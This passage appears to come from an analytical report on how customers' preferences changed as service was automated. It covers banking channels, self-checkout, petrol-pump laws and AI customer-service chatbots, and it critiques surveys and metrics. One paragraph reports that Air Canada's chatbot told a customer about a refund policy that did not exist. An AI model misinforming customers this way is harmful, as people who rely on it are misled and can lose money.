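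| Online bill payment | −0.065 (p = 0.278) | 0.0481 (p = 0.001) | 0.0491 (p = 0.001) |
| Online banking | −0.045 (p = 0.170) | 0.0178 (p = 0.028) | 0.0185 (p = 0.022) |

Each coefficient compares a customer who did all her banking through one type of channel with one who did it all through staff. Self-service overall had no significant link with satisfaction or with staying. Customers who relied on channels with high switching costs were 3.27 percentage points more likely to stay, though they were no more satisfied (the satisfaction coefficient was −0.012). An extra point of satisfaction went with a 1.63-percentage-point higher chance of staying, so satisfaction accounted for −0.012 × 1.63, or about −0.02 percentage points, which is practically none of the difference.

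Heavy users of cash machines were, if anything, slightly less satisfied than customers who used tellers, and they were no more likely to stay with the bank. Customers who had been with the bank longer were less satisfied but less likely to leave.

The effects are small in practice because hardly anyone does all their banking in one way. Even a customer at the 95th percentile for online bill payment used it for only about 16% of her transactions. By the table's coefficient, that would raise her chance of staying by about 0.8 percentage points.

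Customers in the top 5% for use of any one self-service channel were 0.05 points more satisfied than the rest, while lighter users became less satisfied as their use rose. Buell and colleagues conclude that customers tend to choose the channels that suit them, and that banks should offer self-service without forcing people to use it.

The study has serious limits. It is observational, and customers who plan to change banks are unlikely to spend an evening entering their payees, so those who use bill payment may be people who already meant to stay. Problems can also influence which channel a customer uses. Customers who relied on telephone agents were 0.77 points less satisfied, and the bank's executives thought this was probably because people call when something has gone wrong. The researchers had no direct measure of switching costs, so they inferred them from the retention that satisfaction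 didn't explain. Their equations explain about 4% of the variation in who stayed and 1% of the variation in satisfaction.

The sample is also a problem. The bank phoned customers within a day of a branch visit, so the data leave out those who had stopped using branches. Those customers may have been the happiest with self-service, or they may have stopped expecting much from a branch.

*Cost Structure, Customer Profitability, and Retention Implications of Self-Service Distribution Channels* (Campbell and Frei, 2009) partly answers the objection about people who already meant to stay. The study followed customers of a large American bank over thirty months, as some took up online banking. Those who used it were more likely to remain with the bank after one, two and three years, even when the study corrected for the kind of customer who signs up. This strengthens the case that online banking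 itself keeps people at the bank, but it adds no evidence that inconvenience is the reason.

They also found that customers who took up online banking used cash machines and phone menus less, but branches and call centres more. These customers made so many more transactions that the estimated average cost of serving them rose. Carey notes that cash machines did not at first reduce traffic at the counter either, and Florian reports that the number of American tellers grew from 484,000 in 1985 to 539,000 in 2004. Customers can therefore use tellers more even as tellers' share of their banking falls. If a customer goes from ten teller visits a year and no online sessions to twelve visits and forty sessions, her teller share falls from 100% to 23%.

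### From the machine to the phone

Mobile apps have since overtaken cash machines as a way to bank. In October 2025, Morning Consult asked Americans which method they had used most often in the past year to manage their bank accounts. The American Bankers Association's *National Survey* reports that 54% named a mobile app, 22% a website on a computer, 9% a branch, 6% a cash machine and 4% a telephone call.

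Much of the move away from branches happened during the pandemic. According to ABA Banking Journal's *Morning Consult* (2021), the share who mostly used a branch fell from 21% to 10%, while the share who mostly used an app rose from 33% to 44%. The branch share has not recovered. It was 8% in the American Bankers Association's 2024 survey and 9% a year later. Some people who had to try the app probably found that they liked it. But they had far longer than the Tube commuters to form new habits, and some may have had no branch nearby by the end of the pandemic.

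The 2021 report had the headline "Customers Prefer Mobile Apps for Banking", but its figures showed what people used most, which can differ a good deal from what they prefer. Someone who checks her balance on her phone every morning and sees a teller once a month counts as an app user, however much the monthly visit matters to her. In YouGov polling from November 2024 to November 2025, 51% of American adults had visited a branch in the past year. About 78% preferred to handle routine tasks themselves, but about two-thirds wanted a person to deal with a complaint. When applying for loans and credit cards, 48% preferred self-service and 42% preferred a person.

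People may also value a branch they seldom use. ABA Banking Journal's *Survey finds most consumers want to maintain bank branch access* (2026) describes a Santander survey in which 83% of respondents had more confidence in a digital bank that kept physical branches. The American Bankers Association found that 95% of customers rated their bank's website and app as good or better. But these customers were rating what they had, and neither their ratings nor their answers about their most-used method show what they would choose if a branch were as near, and its queue as short, as before.

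### Explaining the change

Cost and convenience explain much of this history. People used machines at night, in a snowstorm and when using a teller cost $3. Learning probably mattered too, since many holdouts in 1985 had never tried a machine, and demonstrations in Atlanta seem to have increased use sharply. There is reasonable evidence of switching costs for online banking and bill payment, but none for cash machines, which customers could use in much the same way at any bank.

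It is much harder to tell whether customers came to expect less of human service, thought less of tellers once they saw them less often, or stopped considering using a teller. Each of these would have raised machine use, and so would discovering that the machine was better. To separate these explanations, a bank would have needed ratings and expectations from the same customers over many years, but the figures for cardholders cover different people at different times.

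Some of the shift in preferences may have come from one generation replacing another, rather than from individuals changing their minds. In 1985, bankers thought older customers were the hardest to persuade. By 1995, a larger proportion of older people were banking electronically, which Carey attributes partly to middle-aged users from the 1980s having grown older.

Bank One decided in 2002 to drop its teller fee, which could have shown how many customers had been avoiding tellers only because of the fee. But the bank was also lengthening branch hours and opening new branches, so even a large return to tellers would have been hard to interpret.

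## What do self-checkout and petrol pumps show about work passed to the customer?

A cash machine does most of the teller's work itself. At a self-checkout, the shopper does the cashier's work by scanning and packing each item and taking care of the payment. At a self-service pump, the driver does the attendant's work. The business saves wages, but the customer benefits only if speed, privacy or price matters more to her than the effort.

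Petrol allows a comparison that banking doesn't, because New Jersey and Oregon banned self-service pumps for decades while the rest of the United States adopted them. Drivers on either side of a state line therefore got used to different options.

### How shoppers came to scan their own groceries

When Dabholkar, Bobbitt and Lee (2003) wrote *Understanding consumer motivation and behavior related to self-scanning in retailing*, big supermarket chains were still testing self-scanning and did not yet know whether shoppers would take to it. According to *Determinants and Outcomes of Customers' Use of Self-Service Technology* (Weijters, Rangarajan and colleagues, 2007), retailers wanted higher productivity, better service and lower costs. Broderick (2026) reports in *Self-checkout may be faster for shoppers, but it comes at a cost* that by October 2026, more than half of transactions in shops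 with self-checkout went through it.

A shop can reach that share whatever its customers prefer. Suppose two staffed tills can each serve 40 customers an hour and six machines can each serve 25. When all of them are busy, the machines handle 150 of the 230 transactions each hour, or 65%. If the shop closes one staffed till, the machines' share rises to 150 of 190, or 79%, even though customers' preferences haven't changed.

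Long queues don't always lead people to use the machines, though. In Estonia, Kerem and Saar (2020) often saw 10 to 15 people waiting for each cashier on ordinary weekday evenings, next to an empty self-checkout area. For *Consumer acceptance of self-service checkouts in Estonian retail market*, they interviewed ten regular users of the machines and took five non-users on two shopping trips each.

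Most of the regular users said they were on autopilot. They no longer considered the staffed till, and only a few chose again on each visit. The non-users had a habit too. Some had been curious at first, but put off trying the machines and then stopped thinking about it. They expected learning the system to take longer than queuing, and several dreaded making mistakes in front of other people.

After the trips, three of the five non-users intended to use self-checkout. One of them had scanned and packed everything by the time the last person in the staffed queue reached the cashier. The other two non-users managed the handheld scanner without trouble but still thought a cashier would have been quicker. The sample was only fifteen people from the researchers' own networks, and those who intended to use self-checkout may not make a habit of it. Still, as with the London commuters, a trial was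 enough to show some people that another option suited them.

Past use and queues therefore probably both affect whether shoppers choose self-checkout. A long queue gives a shopper a reason to try the machine, and trying it can change what she prefers. But we can't tell how much each contributes from the figure of more than half of transactions at self-checkout, because it doesn't include how long people would have waited for a cashier.

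### Effort and loyalty

Customers may use self-checkout willingly and still feel less attached to the shop. Across five studies, Nusrat and Huang (2024), in *Feeling rewarded and entitled to be served*, found that people were more loyal to a shop, meaning more likely to return, when a cashier served them. They attribute this partly to the effort cashiers spare shoppers and partly to shoppers feeling entitled to service. According to 3 News Now, the difference was clearest when shoppers bought more than about 15 items.

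The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reports that some of the studies asked paid participants to imagine themselves at a checkout. Imagining a queue is less tiring than standing in one, so these studies may understate the appeal of self-checkout on a busy evening.

Nusrat and Huang also found that the gap closed when they encouraged people to see the extra work as rewarding. This is a concern for anyone who uses loyalty to measure service, because a shop could raise its score by changing how customers think about the scanning without reducing how much of it they do.

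### When there is no cashier to go to

Shoppers in these studies could usually picture an alternative. *Consequences of Forcing Consumers to Use Technology-Based Self-Service* (Reinders, Dabholkar and Frambach, 2008) examined what happens when there isn't one. Its experiment, set in two railway services (buying tickets and getting travel information), varied whether people had to use the machine. Forced use worsened attitudes to both the machine and the railway, which in turn worsened people's intentions as customers. Offering an employee as a fallback offset the harm. Experience with self-service in general also made people more favourable, which offset some of the harm.

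So people's opinion of a machine depends partly on what else is available. A chatbot could earn better ratings at a company that still answers its phones than at one that doesn't, even if its answers were identical. The experiment measured attitudes and intentions, so it doesn't show whether resentment of a compulsory machine fades over months of use.

The benefit of experience is less certain than the experiment suggests. Reinders, Frambach and Kleijnen (2015), in *Mandatory use of technology-based self-service*, surveyed 267 users of a compulsory chip card for public transport in the Netherlands. People who were expert with technology rated the card lower than novices did, both overall and relative to their expectations. Among these experts, those who also knew the transport service well were more negative still. Experience may make a machine less daunting but also lead people to expect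 more of it. If so, the novices' higher ratings partly reflect their lower expectations.

Ratings of machines may also say less about what customers will do next. Mai and Day (2021), in *Customer satisfaction is caused by different predictors when services are delivered*, surveyed 385 people in China who had ordered fast food both from staff and from machines. A randomiser gave 195 of them questions about ordering from staff and 190 the same questions about ordering from machines. The researchers then estimated how strongly each answer predicted the others. Four links differed significantly between the groups:

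| Link | Ordering from staff | Ordering from a machine |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction to intention to buy again | 0.484 | 0.221 |
| Satisfaction to loyalty | 0.470 | 0.193 |
| Efficiency to satisfaction | 0.178 | 0.480 |
| Usability to satisfaction | 0.533 | 0.124 |

Each extra point of satisfaction with staff was associated with a 0.484-point higher intention to buy again. For satisfaction with a machine, the difference was less than half as large. Mai and Day suggest that machines reduce what customers expect to a "barebone sufficiency level", but they did not measure expectations. Another possible explanation is that ordering screens are so similar across chains that liking one gives customers little reason to return to that restaurant.

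The study randomly assigned people to different questions, not to different ways of ordering, so it compares memories of two kinds of service. Its reporting on usability is also inconsistent. According to the abstract, usability matters more for machines, but in the results table it matters much more for staff. The table is probably right, since Mai and Day discuss the effect as the opposite of what they had predicted.

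### Shops that closed their machines

Retailers have recently become less keen on self-checkout. About a third of those in an annual industry survey planned to invest in it in 2026, well below the 2025 figure, according to TechSpot's *Retailers are pulling back from self-checkout after years of theft* (2026), which attributes the change to theft, errors and doubtful time savings. Shoppers have posted on social media that some Aldi shops removed their machines after a trial. Scinto's *Why Some Aldi Stores Are Saying Goodbye To Self-Checkout Lanes* (2025) links the removals to theft, but such posts are weak evidence of a company's reasons. Walmart was already removing machines from some shops and adding them to others in early 2024, according to Drexel University's *Does Self-Checkout Impact Grocery Store Loyalty?* If theft drives these decisions, the removals are weak evidence of whether customers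 liked the machines.

The same is true of the laws. Long Beach, California, was the first American city to regulate self-checkout, according to LAist's *Long Beach stores get new staffing rules*. Since September 2025 it has required one employee for every three machines and capped self-checkout at 15 items. Supporters cited theft and safety, according to the City of Long Beach's *Grocery Store and Retail Drug Establishment Staffing Requirements Item Follow Up* (2025). Unions campaigned for the rule.

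Many shops responded by closing the machines. The city later surveyed managers and company representatives from 13 affected shops. Donegan (2026) reports in *Monday Morning Coffee* that ten of the shops had shut self-checkout completely and the others had restricted it. The managers and company representatives said customers now faced longer queues and fewer open lanes. Union representatives said service had improved and their members' workload was lighter. Both sides have a stake in the ordinance, and neither account measures what shoppers want.

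Long Beach doesn't show whether shoppers prefer the machine itself or just want to avoid the queue. Testing that would require a staffed till with a short wait, but shoppers there lost the machine and, by the managers' account, had to wait longer for a cashier. Someone who now misses self-checkout may miss only the speed.

Rhode Island could provide a better test. Moran (2026), in *Rhode Island becomes first state to mandate staffing ratio for self-checkout*, reports that the governor has signed a law that takes effect in 2027. The employment lawyers Rosenquist and Stilley (2026) explain in *From Long Beach to Providence* that, from 1 January, grocery shops will need one staffed till for every three machines, except between 8 p.m. and 8 a.m. A shop with six machines and one cashier would have to open a second till or close three machines. If shops open tills and the queues shrink, shoppers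 who prefer the machines should keep using them, and those who were only avoiding queues should return to the cashiers. The night-time exemption also allows a comparison within the same shop, although evening shoppers may differ from daytime ones.

In 2026, Costa Mesa and Santa Ana, also in California, adopted rules like Long Beach's, but theirs require at least one staffed till. On its *Self-Checkout Ordinance* page (2026), the City of Costa Mesa promises a review in 2027.

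### New Jersey, where drivers may not pump

New Jersey banned self-service petrol in 1949. According to the Knee Regulatory Research Center's *The Odd Staying Power of NJ Filling Station Attendants*, a small station had been competing with larger ones by letting drivers fill their own tanks at a lower price. The larger stations asked for a ban, citing safety and jobs. In this case, suppliers narrowed drivers' choices to avoid competition rather than to cut costs.

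The law remains popular. FDU Poll's *NJ Voters Still Prefer Full Service at the Pumps* (2026) found that 64% of voters supported it and 24% opposed it, compared with 63% and 23% in 2012. Fairleigh Dickinson University contacted voters by text message and asked the 2026 question as filler in an experiment on another subject. The margin of error was 4.2 points after weighting, so opinion may have moved slightly, but there is no sign of a large change.

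Other polls seem to give conflicting results. In Rutgers University's *Rutgers-Eagleton Poll*, from early 2022, 73% of residents preferred to have their petrol pumped for them. A few weeks later, the Monmouth University Poll (2022) found that a majority favoured allowing self-service. The answers depend on the options in the question. The universities ran all these polls themselves.

| Poll | Question | Answer |
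|---|---|---|
| FDU Poll, 2026 | Do you support the rule that the station must pump your petrol? | 64% support it |
| Rutgers University, 2022 | Would you rather pump your own or have it pumped? | 73% have it pumped |
| Monmouth University Poll, 2022 | Allow self-service if every station keeps an attendant? | 54% in favour |
| Monmouth University Poll, 2022 | Allow self-service if stations may drop attendants? | 37% in favour |
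| Monmouth University Poll, 2022 | What would you do if full service cost 15 cents a gallon more? | 70% pump their own |

New Jersey drivers' preferences about petrol service changed little between February and April 2022. People can prefer an attendant and also want to be allowed to pump their own petrol when they are in a hurry. Insider NJ's *NJGCA* reports that the association representing the state's station owners complained that the Rutgers poll had presented a false choice, since the bill then under discussion would have kept full service at most stations. Ashley Koning, who directs the poll, had also warned that preferring full service did not mean opposing a self-service option.

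The last row shows how much the choice of self-service depends on price. If the two universities' samples represent the same public, at least 43% of residents (73 + 70 − 100) prefer to be served but would pump their own petrol to save 15 cents a gallon, or $2.25 on a 15-gallon fill. They would choose self-service to save money, but in a record of their purchases they would look like people who enjoy pumping petrol.

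### Oregon, where they now may

Oregon banned self-service petrol in 1951, and in 1982 its voters rejected a proposal to allow it, 57.6% to 42.4%, according to Ballotpedia's *Oregon Require Gas Pump Attendants Initiative (2024)*. The state let rural stations offer self-service at night from 2016 and around the clock from 2018. The fire marshal suspended the ban several times between 2020 and 2022 during heat waves, wildfires and other emergencies. The state ended the ban in August 2023.

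Opinion seems to have moved before the law did. In a Public Policy Polling survey from before the rural changes, 46% of voters were for self-service and 44% against, according to the trade publication CSP Daily News. In January 2016, the insurance company PEMCO reported in *Full-service gas laws fuel debate among Oregon drivers* that 51% of drivers in a poll it had paid for wanted to keep the law as it was, while 41% wanted self-service in every county. By January 2021, 63% of Oregonians in an Oregon Values and Beliefs Center survey favoured letting people pump their own fuel, as Sparling describes in *New statewide poll*. An industry lobbying sheet, *Oregonians want the choice to pump their own gas*, cites that result and a second poll, from October 2021, in which 68% favoured having a choice.

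The rural stations and the emergency suspensions may have reassured people, but the poll questions also changed. PEMCO asked whether to keep the law or change it, while the later polls emphasised being allowed to choose. The New Jersey results show how much difference such wording can make.

Drivers changed their behaviour more slowly than these polls might suggest. The owner of a Shell station in Bend told KTVZ for *'We're here to help'* that about 10% of customers pumped their own petrol when the law changed and 15% to 20% did a month later. Price cannot explain why customers chose self-service or the attendant. According to CSP Daily News' *Full Service to Stay in Oregon, as Gov. Kotek Wants Choice Enforced*, stations outside the exempt rural counties must charge the same for both and keep at least as many full-service pumps as self-service ones.

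This comes closer than the supermarket figures to showing what people choose when both options are available at the same price. But it is one owner's estimate, and the station had no separate self-service lane. At another Bend station, staff approached every car, so a driver who did nothing still got an attendant.

The weather also affected whether drivers wanted to pump their own petrol. In *How Many Oregonians Does It Take to Fill a Tank?* (Trueherz, 2024), Portland attendant Matt Miguel says that everybody wanted to when it was very hot, because the alternative was sitting in a sweltering car with the engine off, and that nobody did when it rained hard. A system trained on these choices would reach opposite conclusions about whether Portlanders like self-service depending on whether its data came from August or November.

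### Pride, price or habit?

Some New Jerseyans are proud of the ban. In the Monmouth poll, 55% thought it was good that theirs was the only state without any self-service, and 34% thought it was bad. Pride may help explain why support for the law has lasted, but it doesn't explain much about what residents want at the pumps. At least 9% must like being the exception and still favour allowing self-service, provided attendants stay. Oregonians had some of the same pride (Miguel thought the old law "made us quirky"), yet a campaign to bring back compulsory attendants failed to submit enough signatures for the 2024 ballot.

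Price matters in a less obvious way. About three-quarters of New Jerseyans expected self-service petrol to cost the same as they already paid, so most of them regard the attendant as free. The best evidence is that he isn't. Melo (2024), in *Self-service bans and gasoline prices*, used Oregon's 2018 change, which covered counties with fewer than 40,000 people. If $P$ is the average price of petrol, the estimate is

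$$(P_{\text{after}} - P_{\text{before}})_{\text{counties that changed}} - (P_{\text{after}} - P_{\text{before}})_{\text{comparison}}.$$

Subtracting the second change removes price movements that affected both groups, such as a rise in the cost of crude oil. By this measure, prices fell 4.4 cents a gallon, or about $90 a year for a household with three drivers, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Poor New Jersey the benefits of self-service gasoline* (2022). Stations that must keep attendants, as Oregon's cities now require, would presumably save less.

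That is well short of the 15 cents in Monmouth's question, so probably fewer people in New Jersey would pump their own gas than the 70% who said they would. A smaller saving might still sway some people. CSP Daily News reports an earlier PEMCO poll in which 49% of drivers around Portland said they would consider changing the law to save five cents a gallon.

The strongest evidence for habit comes from the same poll, in which 63% of the Oregon drivers supported their state's ban, while 60% of drivers in neighbouring Washington, who could already pump their own petrol, opposed having one. PEMCO's spokesman concluded that people prefer what they know. Any difference in taste between the two states is more likely to be a result of their laws than the cause, because the laws diverged in 1951, some twenty years before self-service became popular nationally.

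Whether drivers pump their own petrol depends partly on whether they know how. The manager of the second Bend station said that the people pumping their own were those who had moved from other states. In Portland, attendant Derris Parhm was teaching customers where to put the card and what to press, and said that many would rather stay in the car. These drivers may like being served, or they may be unfamiliar with the pump, like the Estonian shoppers who had never tried self-checkout.

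Support for New Jersey's self-service ban was 68% among voters aged 30 and under and 61% among those over 65, the opposite of what we would expect if habit grew stronger with years of being served. The gap could be chance, since the younger group had only 172 voters. Younger drivers may also have had less time to try pumping petrol elsewhere.

Familiarity explains the pattern better than pride does, and New Jersey drivers' belief that service is free reinforces it. But Washington drivers learned to like the pumps they had, just as Oregon drivers did, so neither state's opinion is an uninfluenced preference that could be used to correct the other's.

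## Have customers come to accept automated customer service?

Customers largely accept machines for simple requests, such as returning a purchase. Most still want to be able to reach a person, and decades of phone menus do not seem to have changed that. Their preferences are harder to observe on the phone than at a supermarket or petrol station, where customers can see whether an employee is free. A caller often can't tell how long the queue for a person is or which menu option leads to it.

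### Cheaper contacts

In a phone menu, a recorded voice lists options and the caller presses a key, either to hear something simple, such as a bank balance, or to join the queue for the right department. Early chatbots worked similarly in text, matching what the customer typed to prepared answers. An AI agent uses a language model to converse and can also act for the customer, for example by issuing a refund. The research firm Gartner (2024) surveyed 187 heads of customer service in the summer of 2024. Only 5% had an AI voicebot in use, and 11% were piloting one.

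Automation could save companies a lot of money. In a trial on websites with staffed live chat, Tannenbaum (2026, *Selling in the Wild*) put the cost of a conversation at $3.40 with an employee and $0.06 with an AI sales agent. The AI figure covers running and monitoring the agent but not building it. Tannenbaum founded the company that sells the agent.

A company saves less if an employee has to finish the job. If the machine costs $c_m$ per contact, an employee costs $c_p$, and a share $h$ of contacts goes on to an employee, the average cost is

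$$c = c_m + h\,c_p.$$

By Tannenbaum's figures, a company that passes 10% of contacts to staff pays $0.40 per contact, while one that passes 65% pays $2.27. Companies therefore have a strong reason to keep customers away from staff, whether or not the automated system has helped them.

Gartner (2026) reported in August that heads of customer service raised their AI spending by 38% while their overall budgets rose by 2%. In a separate survey, only 24% of service heads could show a positive financial return across their AI projects.

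### How giving up can count as success

Companies commonly track three figures: the share of contacts that end without involving an employee (containment), the rating customers give afterwards, and the share of customers who get in touch again about the same problem. Containment most closely reflects the money saved by automation, but it can rise while the service gets worse. If the broadband company doubled the wait for a person, for example, more chatbot users might give up before reaching one, and their contacts would count as contained.

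| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot solves the problem | 500 | 500 |
| Customer reaches a person | 200 | 100 |
| Customer gives up | 300 | 400 |
| Containment | 80% | 90% |

Containment rises because another 100 people gave up.

Counting repeat contacts identifies some of the customers whose problems weren't solved. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that 43% of service chats in August 2024 on Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace, led to another contact about the same issue within seven days. But a customer who drops the matter, or waits eight days to get back in touch, is counted the same as one whose problem was solved. Ratings can miss these customers too, since customers rated only 17% of the Taobao chats.

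This makes companies' success stories hard to judge. Fortune (2024) reported that a chatbot at Klarna, a Swedish payments company, was handling two-thirds of its service chats. Conversations lasted two minutes on average, compared with 11 before, and repeat inquiries had fallen by 25%. Conversations could be short because the chatbot answers quickly or because it soon transfers customers to a person. In *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again, a new landmark*, Ivanova (2025) recounts that Gergely Orosz, a technology writer, tested the chatbot and found that it recited documentation and soon passed him to a person. Klarna credited the fall in repeat inquiries to fewer errors, but they would also have fallen if customers had given up.

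Customers' own accounts suggest that self-service often fails to resolve their issues. In a Gartner survey of 5,728 customers in December 2023, 73% used self-service at some point while dealing with an issue, but it fully resolved only 14% of issues, according to BizTechReports' *Gartner Survey Finds Only 14% of Customer Service Issues Are Fully Resolved*. Even among issues that customers called "very simple", self-service fully resolved only 36%.

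### What customers told Gartner

Gartner (2026) surveyed 3,566 customers in February and March 2026, including some who were buying for a business. Half said that dealing with companies was easier when the companies used generative AI, and 87% thought it essential that such companies also offer a person. At least 37% must have given both answers (50 + 87 − 100), so many people who want a person available also find that AI makes things easier. Customers unwilling to deal with AI most often said that being able to switch to a person might change their minds.

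Gartner (2023) and Gartner (2024) report the company's earlier surveys on automated service. Gartner (2026) gives further results from its latest survey.

| When | Customers | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2022 to Feb 2023 | 497 | Did you use a chatbot in your latest service interaction? | 8% yes |
| Dec 2022 to Feb 2023 | Chatbot users only | Would you use that chatbot again? | 25% yes |
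| Dec 2023 | 5,728 | Would you prefer companies not to use AI for service? | 64% yes |
| Feb to Mar 2026 | 3,566 | Is service easier when companies use generative AI? | 50% yes |
| Feb to Mar 2026 | 3,566 | Did you use a chatbot or digital assistant in your latest service interaction? | 7% yes |
| Feb to Mar 2026 | 3,566 | Would you try a chatbot again after a bad experience? | 27% yes |

The surveys don't show that opposition has softened since 64% of customers wanted no AI, because that question was about what companies should do and the 2026 question was about how easy the service is. Someone can find a chatbot easier and still wish the company employed people instead. Job losses were the second most common worry in the 2023 survey, after difficulty in reaching a person. The 25% and 27% don't show a steady result either, because the first describes people who had used a particular chatbot,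 whatever they thought of it, and the second describes how people expect to react to a bad one.

The two questions about the latest interaction are the most comparable, and the answers show no growth. The earlier survey included 497 people, so its 8% has a margin of error of about plus or minus 2.4 points. Gartner also reports that use of company chatbots has not changed significantly since 2022. Eric Keller, the Gartner analyst responsible for the 2026 results, told CX Dive that about half of customers have been enthusiastic about self-service for some time.

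Low use doesn't necessarily mean customers reject chatbots. In 2026, 49% said they would have been willing to use one in their latest interaction if the company had offered one. Some of them may not have had access to one, while others may have changed their minds when they needed help.

### The company's chatbot or the customer's own

Gartner (2026) reported in July that customers with a service issue were about three times as likely to use an outside AI tool, such as ChatGPT or Gemini, as a company's own chatbot. Use of outside tools had nearly doubled in a year.

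A general dislike of machines can't explain this difference. The technology can even come from the same supplier, since OpenAI makes ChatGPT and also powered Klarna's chatbot. Customers may object to a company's chatbot because it serves the company's interests. Suppose a customer wants to know whether she can cancel a contract without a fee. The company loses money if she can, and it saves money if she gives up before reaching an employee. An outside tool may give her a wrong answer, but its maker doesn't collect the fee and so has less reason to discourage her.

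Customers have some grounds for suspicion. Air Canada's chatbot told a customer about a refund policy that didn't exist, and the airline argued that it wasn't responsible for what the chatbot said. Ivanova reports that the airline had to pay him $880. Customers' worry that they won't be able to reach a person also fits this explanation, because it is more about what the company will do with the technology than how well the technology works.

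Gartner prefers the simpler explanation that many company chatbots only answer questions, while customers want something done. Among customers who use generative AI, 58% have had it complete a task for them. That limitation of company chatbots may explain why they disappoint people, but an outside tool usually can't issue the company's refund either. Convenience probably matters too, because one outside tool works for every company. People may also already be attached to the tool they use.

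The survey can't separate these explanations. A company could test them by offering customers two assistants that run on the same model and have the same powers, one working for the company and the other for an independent consumer body. If customers preferred the second, the likely reason would be whom it works for.

### Faster chats, lower ratings

The strongest evidence on how customers rate an AI agent comes from Taobao. In August 2024, Alibaba randomly assigned 302 of 647 service workers to supervise an AI agent, while the other 345 handled all their chats themselves. The AI handled only standard requests, which made up 5.8% of the 680,676 chats in the study. Wang and colleagues compared how much each group's results changed from the two weeks before the experiment.

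On standard requests, the AI made chats 16.8% shorter, but ratings fell by 0.412 points on a five-point scale. Repeat contacts did not change significantly, although they rose in one alternative analysis. Customers seem to have been less satisfied even though they got roughly as much help in less time.

On all other requests, the same workers' ratings rose by 0.091 points, probably because they could give those chats more attention. Such requests were far more numerous, so the small gain outweighs the large loss in the overall average:

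$$0.058 \times (-0.412) + 0.942 \times 0.091 \approx +0.06$$

Wang and colleagues found no significant change in the average rating across all chats. A manager who looked only at that average would not have known that customers disliked the AI's service.

They also compared the AI's chats with similar ones that a person had handled from the start.

| How the chat went | Share of the AI's chats | Length | Rating | Repeat contacts |
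|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI finished alone | 35.0% | −64.6% | −0.858 | No significant change |
| Software passed on a technical problem | 44.1% | +19.1% | No significant change | No significant change |
| The worker chose to step in | 12.3% | +9.5% | −0.524 | −3.2 points (p < 0.1) |
| Software detected frustration | 8.6% | +40.8% | −0.928 | +6 points |

The first row shows the chats that a company would count as contained, which customers rated almost a full point lower. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the AI's style of communication, since these customers were no more likely to come back. These comparisons are less reliable than the main result because chats were not randomly assigned to each kind. The first row may also include customers who gave up quietly.

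Human workers were much more useful when they took over before the customer became frustrated. Those who took over a technical problem kept ratings level, whereas those who took over a chat with an angry customer sent fewer messages and offered fewer solutions. In the railway experiment by Reinders and colleagues, having an employee as a fallback offset the harm of forcing customers to use a machine. The Taobao results suggest that the employee also has to step in early. *Customer Service Operations* (2026), which models chatbots as gatekeepers, adds that customers who are transferred late often have to start again.

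The Taobao agent is more than two years old, and AI models have improved greatly since. Tannenbaum's trial, from May to September 2026, had a more favourable result. On 20 websites, visitors who chatted with the AI during staffed hours bought something or took a similar step 11.26% of the time, compared with 11.20% for those who chatted with an employee. Average satisfaction was 4.42 out of 5 for the AI and 4.43 for the employees.

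Customers may therefore have become as satisfied with a good AI as with a person, at least when shopping. But no independent statistician reviewed the trial, many of the sites came from Tannenbaum's own network, and only about one conversation in ten produced a rating. The paper also gives two limits for how far sales could fall short and still count as matching the employees, 10% in the design and 7% in the results, though the estimate meets both. The visitors were deciding what to buy, so they had less reason to be angry than someone disputing a bill, and the AI could transfer them to a person if they asked.

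### Telling customers that they are talking to a machine

Tannenbaum's AI introduced itself as an AI, which an earlier experiment suggested would sharply reduce its sales. In *Frontiers: Machines vs. Humans*, Luo and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to sales calls from chatbots or human workers. Chatbots that did not identify themselves sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When the chatbot identified itself before the conversation, purchases fell by more than 79.7%. Customers became curt and thought the chatbot was less knowledgeable and less caring, although it was as competent as before.

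Xu, Dai and Yan (2024), in *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, found a much smaller effect among 11,000 truck drivers who received calls from a freight platform. Telling drivers that the caller was a chatbot made them about 11% less likely to respond. Adding interjections and filler words to the chatbot's speech raised responses by more than 5.6%, although the offer was no better.

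The three studies don't form a trend toward acceptance, even though the effect shrinks from 80% to 11% and then to almost nothing. Luo's customers received a sales call they hadn't asked for, the drivers received calls connected with their work, and Tannenbaum's visitors opened the chat themselves. Tannenbaum's trial also had no undisclosed AI for comparison, so it doesn't measure the harm from disclosure. The 2019 study gives better evidence that experience matters, since disclosure did less harm among customers who had used AI before.

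### Simple requests and serious ones

Whether customers accept automated service depends on the task. In the YouGov polling on banks, most people preferred to handle routine tasks themselves but wanted a person for a complaint. This seems sensible given Gartner's early 2023 survey of chatbot users, in which customers who used a chatbot at some point resolved 58% of returns and cancellations but only 17% of billing disputes. Yet they were only 2% more likely to use a chatbot for a return than for a billing dispute, so many had not learned what chatbots were good at. Those resolution rates predate today's AI agents, the best of which probably do better.

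Solving the problem may not be enough to win customers over. In a poll by Gladly and Wakefield Research, 88% of customers said that AI, or AI followed by a person, had resolved their issue, but only 22% said the experience made them prefer the company, according to ITPro's *Your customers aren’t keen on that customer service chatbot you introduced*. The poll is weak evidence because Gladly sells customer service software and benefits if companies think their current chatbots annoy customers, but the result is consistent with the low ratings on Taobao.

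Klarna also changed course to keep a person available. In 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that the company had put too much weight on cost, which lowered quality, and that customers should always be able to reach a human. The scheme to provide human agents had only two freelancers when he announced it, and a spokesperson said Klarna was "very much still AI-first", though headlines described a retreat from AI. By the third quarter of 2025, Klarna's AI was doing the work of 853 full-time agents and had saved $60 million, Siemiatkowski said, according to CX Dive. Gartner (2026) reported that 31% of service leaders had made or were planning AI-driven layoffs of frontline staff, while 85% were giving their human agents new tasks.

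Customers still want to reach a person after many years of phone menus. There is no 1990s figure comparable to Gartner's 87%, so the demand might once have been stronger. It may have lasted because the machines kept failing at difficult problems, in which case better AI could weaken it. If customers mainly distrust the company's motives, better AI won't reduce the demand much.

Some governments now protect the option of speaking to a person by law. Spain passed a customer service law in December 2025 that covers large companies and suppliers of basic services such as electricity. It entitles customers who reach a machine to ask for a person, and it sets a target of answering 95% of calls within three minutes. Without that target, long queues could make the right much less useful. The law gave companies a year to adapt.

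## Do algorithmic feeds satisfy preferences or change them?

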